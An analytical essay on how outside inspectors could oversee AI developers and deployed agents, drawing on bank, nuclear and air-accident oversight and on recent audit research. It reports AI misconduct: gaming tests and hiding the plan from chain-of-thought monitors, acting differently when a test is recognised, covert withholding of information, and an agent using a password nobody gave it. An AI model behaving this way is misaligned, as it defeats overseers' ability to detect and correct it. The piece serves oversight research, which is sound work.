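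The second version revealed two incidents that the first would have missed, but it also lost the company a day's work and caused a misunderstanding that an engineer could have avoided. The delay hardly matters for duplicate customer records. If the agent had been dispatching ambulances, a fifteen-hour pause might have done more harm than the stolen password, and the company would have needed a substitute system or a rule that let the agent continue under close supervision.

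Reviewing every alert this way would take too many people. If a monitor raises 200 alerts a week and each takes an inspector three hours, the work needs 15 full-time inspectors. If the operator considers five of those alerts serious, the inspector could instead review those five and a random tenth of the other 195. That is about 25 alerts, or 75 hours of work, which two people could do. An alert that the operator wrongly dismissed would have only a 10% chance of review. But if the operator wrongly dismissed ten in a year, the inspector would have about a 65% chance of reviewing at least one, and the operator couldn't know in advance which alerts would be chosen. The inspector has to draw the sample from the custodian's copy, because an operator who supplied the sample could leave out incriminating alerts.

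### Bank examiners

Anthropic has chosen bank supervision as its model. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every company building the most advanced AI should give a team of outside evaluators "employee-like" access, citing the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that such evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given this access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company computers, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso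 de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks to find risks before they affect the public.

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks. Federal law lets its examiners thoroughly examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The agency has traditionally kept teams of examiners at the largest banks all year, where they read loan files, internal audit reports and the banks' risk models. A bank cannot send them away, because it needs the government's charter to do business.

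Bank examiners have much less freedom to publish. Their reports and ratings are confidential, and even the bank may not release them. The public normally learns of a problem only if the agency takes formal action against the bank. The ratings are kept secret because news of a poor one could lead depositors to withdraw their money, causing a bank that might have recovered to fail.

METR has more power to publish than a bank examiner, because Anthropic can require some redactions in its reports but cannot veto them. Unlike a bank examiner, though, METR has no legal authority over the company it inspects. Anthropic granted it access voluntarily, and no law stops the company from ending that access. Amodei seems to accept that this is a weakness, since his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Bank examiners can also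 measure a bank against accounting rules and capital requirements, but AI has few standards that are as settled.

Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He added that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. He expects that six people with the same access as employees will receive as many documents as employees do, spend most of their time keeping up and leave important material unread. He still prefers six people to none, and calls the arrangement a pilot.

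Krell is right that six people can't vouch for everything a company does, and their silence about a system shouldn't be taken as approval. They can still be useful without reading everything, for the same reason the random sample in the password example was useful, provided that METR chooses what to look at and Anthropic's staff don't know the choice beforehand. Krell suggests checking whether the number of evaluators grows with the models' abilities. That test is sensible, but the amount of activity to inspect would be a better measure than ability, since a modest model running a million agents may produce more to read than a far more capable one running ten.

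### Nuclear inspectors

The resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations may be a closer match for what Amodei describes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began posting inspectors at the stations in the late 1970s, and a site usually has at least two. The commission's authority comes from the Atomic Energy Act and from the licence it issues, which the owner needs to run the reactor.

The commission's rules require the owner to give inspectors an office and the same immediate access as regular plant employees, subject to the usual security and radiation precautions. The owner's staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors can walk into the control room at night, watch a test or read the maintenance records, but they don't operate the reactor. If they find something dangerous, they report it, and the commission can order a shutdown. The commission also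 publishes its inspection reports, except for material that would help an attacker.

This arrangement separates the powers better than banking does, because the inspectors can look without notice and the public can read the results. The rule against warnings would transfer easily to an AI company, where staff who administer the logs could not tell colleagues which ones an inspector had opened.

Other parts of nuclear inspection would be harder to apply to AI. A reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, while a developer can replace a model in an afternoon and run thousands of copies of it in several countries. An inspector would learn almost nothing by walking around a data centre. A reactor's licence also sets limits on, for example, temperature and pressure, so an inspector knows when the owner has exceeded one. Nobody has agreed on a comparable limit for, say, how often an agent may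 look for a way round its permissions.

### Air accident investigators

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil aviation accidents under its own federal statute. Congress made the board fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's aviation regulator. Its investigators can enter the accident site, examine the wreckage and obtain the airline's records. They also read the two flight recorders that the law requires airliners to carry, one for measurements such as speed and altitude and the other for cockpit sound.

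The airline and the manufacturer can help the board establish the facts, because they know the aircraft best. They may suggest conclusions, but the board's own staff do the analysis and the board decides the probable cause. This is a practical answer to the "side door" problem, because the investigators get the engineer's knowledge without giving her a vote. The board publishes its findings and a transcript of the relevant cockpit conversation, but the law forbids it to release the recording. It makes recommendations, and the regulator must reply to them, but the board cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline.

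A July 2026 METR post outlines how independent researchers could investigate after an AI agent acts against people's intentions, including the questions they should answer, the access they might need and how they should share the results. Investigators could use an AI system's log as they use a plane's flight recorder, but only if the log survives, and developers mostly decide for themselves what to keep. An air crash is also nearly impossible to hide, but nobody noticed the intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal for weeks, so investigators who wait for an accident would not have known to come. An altimeter reading has an agreed meaning, whereas a model's written reasoning may leave out the real cause of what it did.

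American aviation rules add another separation by barring the regulator from using a cockpit voice recording to fine a pilot or take away a licence. Pilots who expected punishment for what they said would have a reason to say less, and future investigators would have less evidence. AI developers have found a stronger form of this problem.

### Why whoever rewards a model shouldn't read its thoughts

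Developers train reasoning models partly by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make the kind of text that scored well more likely. The grader might be a simple program or another AI model.

Suppose the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests, and a pass earns one point. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, so it earns 0.6 on average. The model can also cheat by tampering with the tests, which always earns the full point. The developer notices that the model writes its plan to cheat in its chain of thought. To stop the cheating, the developer lets the grader read that text and deduct a point for any such plan. Cheating with a written plan now earns nothing, but cheating without one still earns a point. If the model ever cheats without writing a plan during training, the process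 will reinforce it, and the penalty may remove the written plans without removing the cheating.

OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained a reasoning model on programming tasks in which it sometimes cheated, and used a second model to read its chain of thought. The second model detected cheating more reliably from the reasoning than from the actions alone. The researchers then made the second model's verdict part of the reward, so that the first model lost points when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The first model still cheated in many cases, but its chain of thought no longer mentioned the plan, and the second model missed much of the cheating. The researchers advised developers not to put strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought.

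A later paper, *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (Zolkowski, Xing and colleagues, 2025), used prompts alone to pressure models into concealing a harmful goal, in both toy and more realistic tasks. Monitoring worked well without this pressure. Under strong pressure, some models completed the harmful task and evaded the monitor, although they concealed less in their internal chain of thought than in reasoning written out as part of the answer. That difference is mildly encouraging for an inspector who can read the raw text. The experiment changed only the prompts, so it doesn't show what months of training pressure would do.

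OpenAI's practice in 2026 is to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that score its models. In terms of the seven powers, this takes one kind of reading away from whoever runs the training. An outsider who sees only the model's answers cannot confirm that a developer follows such a rule. An inspector could check by reading the grader's code and the records of what each grader received. The inspector should look for accidents as well as deliberate breaches, since one wrong setting could expose the chain of thought to a grader for weeks.

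The inspector could cause the same damage indirectly. Suppose he reports 50 transcripts in which a model planned to deceive someone, and the developer trains the model until it no longer produces text like that. His next inspection may find nothing even if the model still plans to deceive people. The developer has to do something about the 50 cases, but it would be safer to look for what caused them, such as a task that rewards cheating, and to keep some of the inspector's tests out of training. Even then, if staff read the reasoning of several versions of a model and release the one that looks best, they are selecting for reasoning that looks good, though much more weakly than a grader that scores millions of attempts.

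### Taking judgement away from the system

In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) argues for a more radical separation. He compares a company that governs its own AI to a football team that referees its own match, whose decisions would not count as refereeing even if they were fair. His technical argument is that a system cannot verify its own judgement, because whatever corrupts the system may corrupt the judgement too. He therefore proposes separating the judgement function, which decides whether an action is acceptable, from the reasoning function, which produces the action.

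In Sawaf's design, an independent "judgment layer" sits between the AI system and its users. Every prompt passes through it, as does every response or action before taking effect. Someone other than the operator builds and maintains the layer, which applies rules written by governments. Outside authorities can inspect its decisions. Sawaf wants it to work continuously because an annual audit is too slow for a system that acts within seconds.

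Sawaf is right that errors shared by the system and its judge are a serious problem, but he treats independence as all or nothing. A company's separate monitoring model can catch some of its main model's errors, and an outside judge built on a similar model might miss just as many. Researchers could measure how often a system and its judge fail together, but Sawaf's paper is a conceptual argument with no experiment.

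The layer would also combine several powers that are safest kept apart. It would read everybody's prompts, interpret the system's actions and block any it classed as unacceptable. Whoever controlled it could see at least as much of people's private conversations as the operator could, and could also veto the system's actions. Sawaf's provision for inspecting the layer's decisions would help, but the layer would itself be part of running the AI and would need its own inspector.

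It is also unclear whether the layer could escape the dependence on developers that Sawaf criticises. Developers would send their traffic through it only if they agreed to or the law required it. People who run open-weight models on their own machines could leave it out. Sawaf says that serious oversight has to reach a system's internal reasoning, but the layer he describes receives what passes between the system and its users. An agent that planned something harmful in its chain of thought and took only innocent-looking steps towards it could pass every check.

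## How much must an inspector be able to see?

Sawaf's judgement layer would see about as much of a system as an auditor with black-box access. Until 2024, outside auditors of the most advanced closed models rarely had much more access than that. Researchers have since argued about how much more an inspector needs to see, and in November 2026 one group published measurements.

### The 2024 case against black-box audits

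Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that nobody can audit an AI system rigorously from its inputs and outputs alone. There are too many possible inputs to test. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^100 possible 20-token prompts, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter. If a backdoor responds to one odd phrase, tests that don't include the phrase will almost certainly miss it.

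An auditor with black-box access also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter, and someone who stole the model's weights could run it without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself also helps little, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

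White-box access gives an auditor stronger methods. With gradients, which measure how a small change in one of the model's numbers would change its output, the auditor can search for harmful inputs much faster than by guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on chosen examples, to find out whether a dangerous ability that safety training had suppressed comes back. Outside-the-box access helps an auditor trace a fault to the data or decision that caused it.

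Companies had resisted giving auditors access to their systems' internals. Casper and colleagues quote Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, and they call that claim unsubstantiated. They also asked auditors to state what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret an audit that found no problems. That advice still seems right. The paper reviews what each kind of access makes possible, but it doesn't measure how much that access adds to a particular audit, so a developer could fairly ask why an auditor needed the weights to answer a given question.

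### Levels of access and levels of assurance

By early 2026 some outside evaluators were receiving the raw chain of thought, though often for only about a week. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access for people who test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help somebody build a biological weapon. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

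At Access Level 1, evaluators have at least 20 working days with the model. They can read its chain of thought, turn off its filters and try a version without safety training, but they can't see its internals. This lets them rule out obvious dangerous abilities. Access Level 2 adds the probability the model gave to each token, fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data and a detailed account of the developer's tests. Evaluators can then estimate more reliably what the model could do if someone trained it further or got past its filters. At Access Level 3, they also get the activations and gradients, a breakdown of the training data and the developer's full internal test reports. They can then look for hidden abilities and check whether the developer reported its own results correctly.

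Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In January 2026, they considered Level 2 feasible for companies and knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

All three levels are for testing, and none includes the logs of real use that an inspector of a deployed system would need first.

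Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead ask how far outsiders can rely on an auditor's conclusions about a whole company. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | What may escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system from outside, with its chain of thought, and a few internal documents | Standard tests found no dangerous ability | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals |
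| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, staff | The company's reported tests are genuine, and it followed its release rules in the cases examined | Faults outside the samples; sustained deception |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models' internals, detailed logs, any system or decision | The company has made no large undisclosed training run | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
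| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced visits | The company is keeping an agreement, even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has foreseen |

An auditor at AAL-1 takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. If one company passes an audit at AAL-1 and another passes at AAL-3, the public has much better grounds for trusting the second.

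Brundage and colleagues also warn against judging a whole company by one part of it. A company might guard its public service well but store its weights carelessly, so an auditor who tested only the service would underestimate the danger. Because results go out of date, Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to lapse when the model or its settings change materially. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought both could be feasible by 2027 if companies and governments invested soon.

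Stephen Casper is an author of both proposals and the 2024 paper, so they are not three independent opinions. The levels also rest largely on the authors' judgement. Some experimental evidence supports deeper access. In one auditing game, a team with a model's weights and training data found an objective that researchers had hidden in the model, while a team that could only query it did not.

### When more data can replace deeper access

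Developers would rather let an auditor ask more questions than hand over a model's internals, so it would be useful to know when extra questions are enough. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this with simulated auditors.

Each simulated auditor is a probe, a small neural network that receives information about a target model and learns from labelled examples to answer one question about it. The researchers varied the probe's access to the target, the amount of data it received, and its computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the target's answer. Higher levels added the raw score or probabilities behind the answer, and then the activations of the target's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with those nearest the output. The researchers measured data by the number of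 queries or transcripts and computing power by the size of the probe. They ran each combination 64 times and looked for combinations that did equally well, since an auditor could substitute one for another.

For the first task, the probe had to estimate a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|.

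The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of many sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.

The second task was to catch a developer who cheats in an audit by answering the auditor's query with the model's answer to a different input. The researchers trained another 1,500 small models for this task. To make the cheating hard to spot, they chose a similar input on which the model was about equally confident but gave the opposite answer.

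The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The system prompt instructed the model either to be truthful or to deceive, and a user asked whether a simple statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

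The table shows the effect of adding each resource. For fairness, it shows how much the average error fell, with error measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For the other tasks, it uses AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest reply as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Task | More access | More data | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
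| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Switched answers | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies | First hidden layer adds 0.13; each later one adds 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

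Access made little difference to the fairness estimate because the gap is a difference in the model's answers, which anyone can see. Suppose a bank's system approves 50% of men and 40% of women. With 100 applications from each group, an inspector's estimate of the gap is typically off by about seven percentage points, nearly as much as the gap itself. With 10,000 from each group, the typical error is 0.7 points. To improve the estimate, the inspector needs more applications, and seeing the weights would add little.

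For the switched answers, by contrast, a probe that saw only the model's yes or no did no better than chance, however many queries it had, because either answer could have come from an honest developer. Seeing the hidden layer nearest the input helped, probably because that layer keeps traces of the model's actual input. A developer could try to fake those activations too, but it would have to make many numbers consistent with one another.

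Lie detection fell between these two. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. A developer could nearly make up for withholding the internals by supplying 30 times as much data. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the probe scored 0.98. From the reply text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so an access rule that suits one model may be wrong for another.

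More data or computing power can replace access when the data the inspector can see contains the answer but makes it hard to pick out, not when that data contains no trace of it. This is compatible with what Charnock and colleagues had written in January. They said that different kinds of access do not appear to be substitutable, but their main example was the backdoor, which may leave no trace in ordinary answers. They also accept that deeper access can partly compensate for a short visit, since an evaluator who sees a model's probabilities needn't estimate them from hundreds of repeated answers.

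The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on. With all the data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind, where a model under pressure gives a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Extra transcripts usually made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse, and extra access did the same for some kinds. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise a model that had been told to lie, which would be little use to an inspector looking for a model that lies without instructions.

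Contracts shouldn't rely on the study's exact exchange rates. Two of the three tasks used tiny models with five inputs and artificial data, and the lies in the third came from a benchmark. The trade-off charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, and an auditor couldn't know in advance which run that would be. Better methods, however, might get more from the same resources. The study also left out logs, weights and training data, which matter a great deal to an inspector of a deployed system, although the authors say their method could cover them.

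### Models that recognise a test

A tester with plenty of data can still draw the wrong conclusion if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness makes black-box tests for deception unreliable, because a deceptive model could behave well until the test was over.

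A model sometimes writes in its chain of thought that it seems to be in a test, and a reader can count these remarks, but it may also recognise a test without writing so. Using probes and a tool that translates activations into words, Anthropic found unwritten awareness in its Claude Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for written awareness. A newer translation tool, the Natural Language Autoencoder, showed signs of unwritten awareness 16% of the time. These rates are not settled, because they depend heavily on the method, but someone reading only the chain of thought would apparently have missed most cases.

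A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this on OpenAI's o3 model by editing its reasoning. When they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. In two of its models, Anthropic suppressed the internal activations associated with being tested, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

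An outsider with ordinary black-box access could not have run any of these experiments. Apollo Research therefore asks for access to the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer suppresses test awareness in its own evaluations, Apollo Research wants outsiders to be able to do the same. It tests models for a living and would use the access it recommends, and it wrote the post with AVERI, the organisation where Miles Brundage works. Still, it is right that an outsider can't verify a developer's results with less access than the developer's own staff need to trust them, and the o3 result is strong evidence for this.

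Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for an inspector who reads records of real work. The agent that used the administrator's password was merging real customer records, and the log records what it did whether or not it suspected a test. The inspector can also compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real work. If a model never uses someone else's password in 1,000 tests but does so once in 1,000 similar jobs for customers, the inspector has a reason to look closer, although chance alone could explain the difference. Chance would be a much less likely explanation if the model did so in none of 10,000 tests and 10 of 10,000 jobs.

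### What the reasoning and the activations reveal

The chain of thought is most useful to an inspector when a model has to reason at length. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which put each token through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write intermediate results in the text and read them back. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that monitoring works best against harms that need complex reasoning and will miss those that don't. An agent planning a long break-in would probably have to write some of the plan down, but it could paste a password into a public file without writing anything about it first.

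Recent evidence on the chain of thought is less encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the full safety report describes a "substantial" decrease across most lengths of output. OpenAI's tests measure whether the chain of thought contains enough information to reveal misbehaviour. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that its standard tests also show the decline. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors in tests that instructed it to do so.

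OpenAI also says that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. That may well reflect a real improvement, but if the flags came partly from reading the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. An inspector could check by comparing the two models on actions alone, such as deleting files and running unauthorised commands. OpenAI itself concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

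Changes in how developers build models could make the text even less informative. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm over OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra. A looped Transformer runs its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

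Activations are an obvious alternative to the chain of thought, since a model can't answer without computing them. But an inspector needs a tool to interpret them, and Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that a tool trained on one sort of lie may be close to useless on another. The Frontier Model Forum said in January that such methods couldn't yet replace reading the chain of thought. For now, an inspector should treat both the reasoning text and the activations as fallible and check them against the record of what the agent did. If the text describes only reading a file but the log contains a command to delete it, the inspector has found a problem without having to decide whether the text or the activations are generally more reliable.

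### How many transcripts must an inspector read?

Even an inspector with complete access can't read everything. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 shows a serious fault and he picks transcripts at random. If p is the share of transcripts with the fault and n is the number he reads, his chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a fault appears in one transcript in 10,000, an inspector who reads 10,000 transcripts has only a 63% chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance, he must read about three divided by the fault's frequency, which here is 30,000. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person. If he recognised the fault only half the time, he would need to read about 60,000.

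An inspector who reads 30,000 transcripts and finds no fault can say with 95% confidence that the fault occurs in fewer than about one transcript in 10,000. At a rate just under that limit, a service that handles ten million sessions a day would still have nearly 1,000 faulty ones.

The formula assumes that he draws each transcript separately from the complete log. If he instead picked a few customers at random and read all their sessions, he could easily miss a fault that affected only one customer.

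An inspector who can run targeted searches needs to read far less. Suppose the log holds a million transcripts, and in 100 of them an agent used a credential that nobody had given it. The inspector searches for the word "password" and gets 1,000 results, 60 of which show the fault. Because 6% of the results show it, reading about 50 of them, roughly four hours' work, gives him a 95% chance of finding a case.

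But his search will mostly find the faults he expected. In the other 40 cases, the agent used an access key and the word "password" never appeared, so he could read all 1,000 results without learning about the keys. He also can't treat 6% as the rate for the whole service, because it is 600 times too high. Casper and colleagues similarly point out that the results of black-box tests depend on how the evaluator chooses the inputs.

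An inspector with enough computing power could have an AI model read the whole log and look for more than one word. Suppose 100 out of a million transcripts are faulty, and the model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 90 faulty transcripts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged transcripts would be faulty. If the model relied on the chain of thought, it would probably do worse on a model like Astra. If it relied on activations, it might miss any kind of fault it hadn't been trained on.

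The inspector can limit the bias by adding a random sample of the transcripts that the search left out. Brundage and colleagues recommend random sampling of logs because it helps reveal whether a company has withheld something. In the password example, only about one in 25,000 of the remaining transcripts is faulty, so he would have to read about 75,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding an access-key case. He might instead read all 1,000 search results and 5,000 random transcripts from the rest, which would give him an 18% chance of finding the access keys in any one month. If the fault continued at the same rate and he drew a new sample every month, his chance would reach about 91% within a year. This reading would take about three people working full time, but once they had found one access key they could search for the others.

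## How can an inspector look without taking secrets or exposing users?

To find those access keys, the inspector's team would read 6,000 transcripts a month. Many would contain strangers' private affairs, and a few would contain keys that still worked. An inspection therefore has to protect users' conversations as well as the developer's model weights and trade secrets. It also has to prevent both the operator and the inspector from altering the logs, because otherwise nobody could rely on them.

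Developers guard weights closely because they are expensive to train and a thief could misuse them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and later models have probably cost much more. Trade secrets can also leak without anyone stealing the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who sees the probability a model gives to each token may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

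Inspectors sometimes need private data. For example, testing whether a lending system discriminates may require personal details about loan applicants, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. The agency concluded that somebody has to vet researchers before they see sensitive parts of a system, and then monitor and limit what they do.

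Attackers also target inspectors. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, but METR treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

### Supervised rooms

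The simplest safeguard is to bring the inspector to the data. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI to test how it monitors its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's computers, which never left the premises. They could read internal code and documents and question some of the technical staff.

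*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter arrangement called a clean room. The auditor works on a remote desktop that connects only to approved systems, with the clipboard, external drives and screen capture turned off. Software logs everything the auditor does. The auditor would have to visit a secure room at the developer's headquarters to see the most sensitive material, such as the encryption keys for the weights. Companies planning a merger and governments holding classified documents use similar rooms.

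A slow connection also makes a model's weights harder to steal, but it does almost nothing to protect users. At one megabit per second, copying a trillion weights of one byte each would take about 93 days, and somebody would probably notice. A 5,000-word transcript would take about a quarter of a second, so all 6,000 of the month's transcripts could be copied in under half an hour.

A secure room can't stop an inspector from remembering what he reads. Although he can't memorise a trillion numbers, he can easily remember that a developer's new training method failed, which might save a rival months of work. The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking such information to competitors. The usual remedy is a confidentiality agreement with penalties. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend such agreements but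 add that they shouldn't weaken protection for whistleblowers.

A supervised room also gives the company some power over the inspection. If the company keeps the log of what the inspector opens, its staff can work out what he suspects and prepare an explanation or interfere with the inspection. That log should go to the custodian. The inspector also can't tell from the company's laptop whether the files on its screen are complete and unaltered.

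Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site visits to remote access, but consider them difficult when the inspector comes from another country. Governments may suspect espionage, and AI has no international authority like the one that inspects nuclear sites.

### Permissions by role

An inspection team can limit the damage from a leak by giving each member only the access they need. Gomez and colleagues propose that general auditors read policies and financial records on ordinary company systems, while technical evaluators examine weights and security incidents in a clean room. Access can also expire after a fixed time or be limited to a certain number of queries. Apollo Research had similar limits when it read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini while testing them for deception.

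The inspector's own organisation can divide access in the same way. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, and only the researchers testing it can see what it writes. Staff can log in to most services only from approved devices. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as the title of a calendar entry on a meeting-room display. If staff say that METR doesn't have access to one model, people may draw conclusions when staff decline to answer about another.

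These measures reduce the number of people who could leak a given secret, but they can separate pieces of evidence that make sense only together. In the case of the administrator's password, one auditor might read the rule that deletes logs after 30 days, and another might read the log of the agent's break-in. Neither would notice that the rule was about to delete that log. At least one member of the team needs to see both, and that person will be the most attractive target for a bribe.

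### Secure hardware enclaves

A secure enclave is a computer chip, or part of one, that keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Before anyone sends it data, the chip computes a hash of the software it is running, which is a short code that changes if anybody alters the software. The chip signs the hash using secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it. Each party then compares the signed hash with the hash of the software the parties agreed to run. This check is called attestation. If the hashes match, the parties send their data through encrypted connections, and the enclave runs the program and releases only the agreed result.

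*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small 2024 trial by the nonprofit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The participants used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset as harmless stand-ins for the secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent most of the rest preparing and approving the computation. At that pace, an inspector following up 20 leads a day would need about nine hours of other people's time.

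In 2026 Google ran a trial with real secrets, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the trial in August, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gave the technical details in November. AVERI tested the model with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry body that makes AI benchmarks, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither tester could see the weights and that Google couldn't see the prompts or the replies.

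In principle, nobody could read the data unless the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer colluded, but the testers had to trust Google more than that because it owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. The plan had been to let each side hide code that called only approved functions that couldn't send data out. Google's model depended on private code that would have taken too much work to replace, so outsiders couldn't inspect all of it, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash.

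Trask and colleagues acknowledge these gaps, but they all work for organisations that took part in the trial, and no outside team has yet tried to break the arrangement. The trial is good evidence that two organisations can run such a test on a commercial model. It is weaker evidence for the largest models, because it used a single graphics chip. A large model needs many chips, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips might reveal how the model works.

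Both trials tested a model on questions the evaluator supplied. In an inspection of a deployed system, the operator would load its logs into the enclave and the inspector would supply a program to analyse them. Attestation could confirm that the right program ran, but not that the logs were genuine. The same problem arises if a developer loads a better-behaved model than the one its customers use. An inspector can catch that substitution by comparing a hash of the tested weights with a hash of the deployed ones, as long as the second hash comes from somewhere the developer can't alter it.

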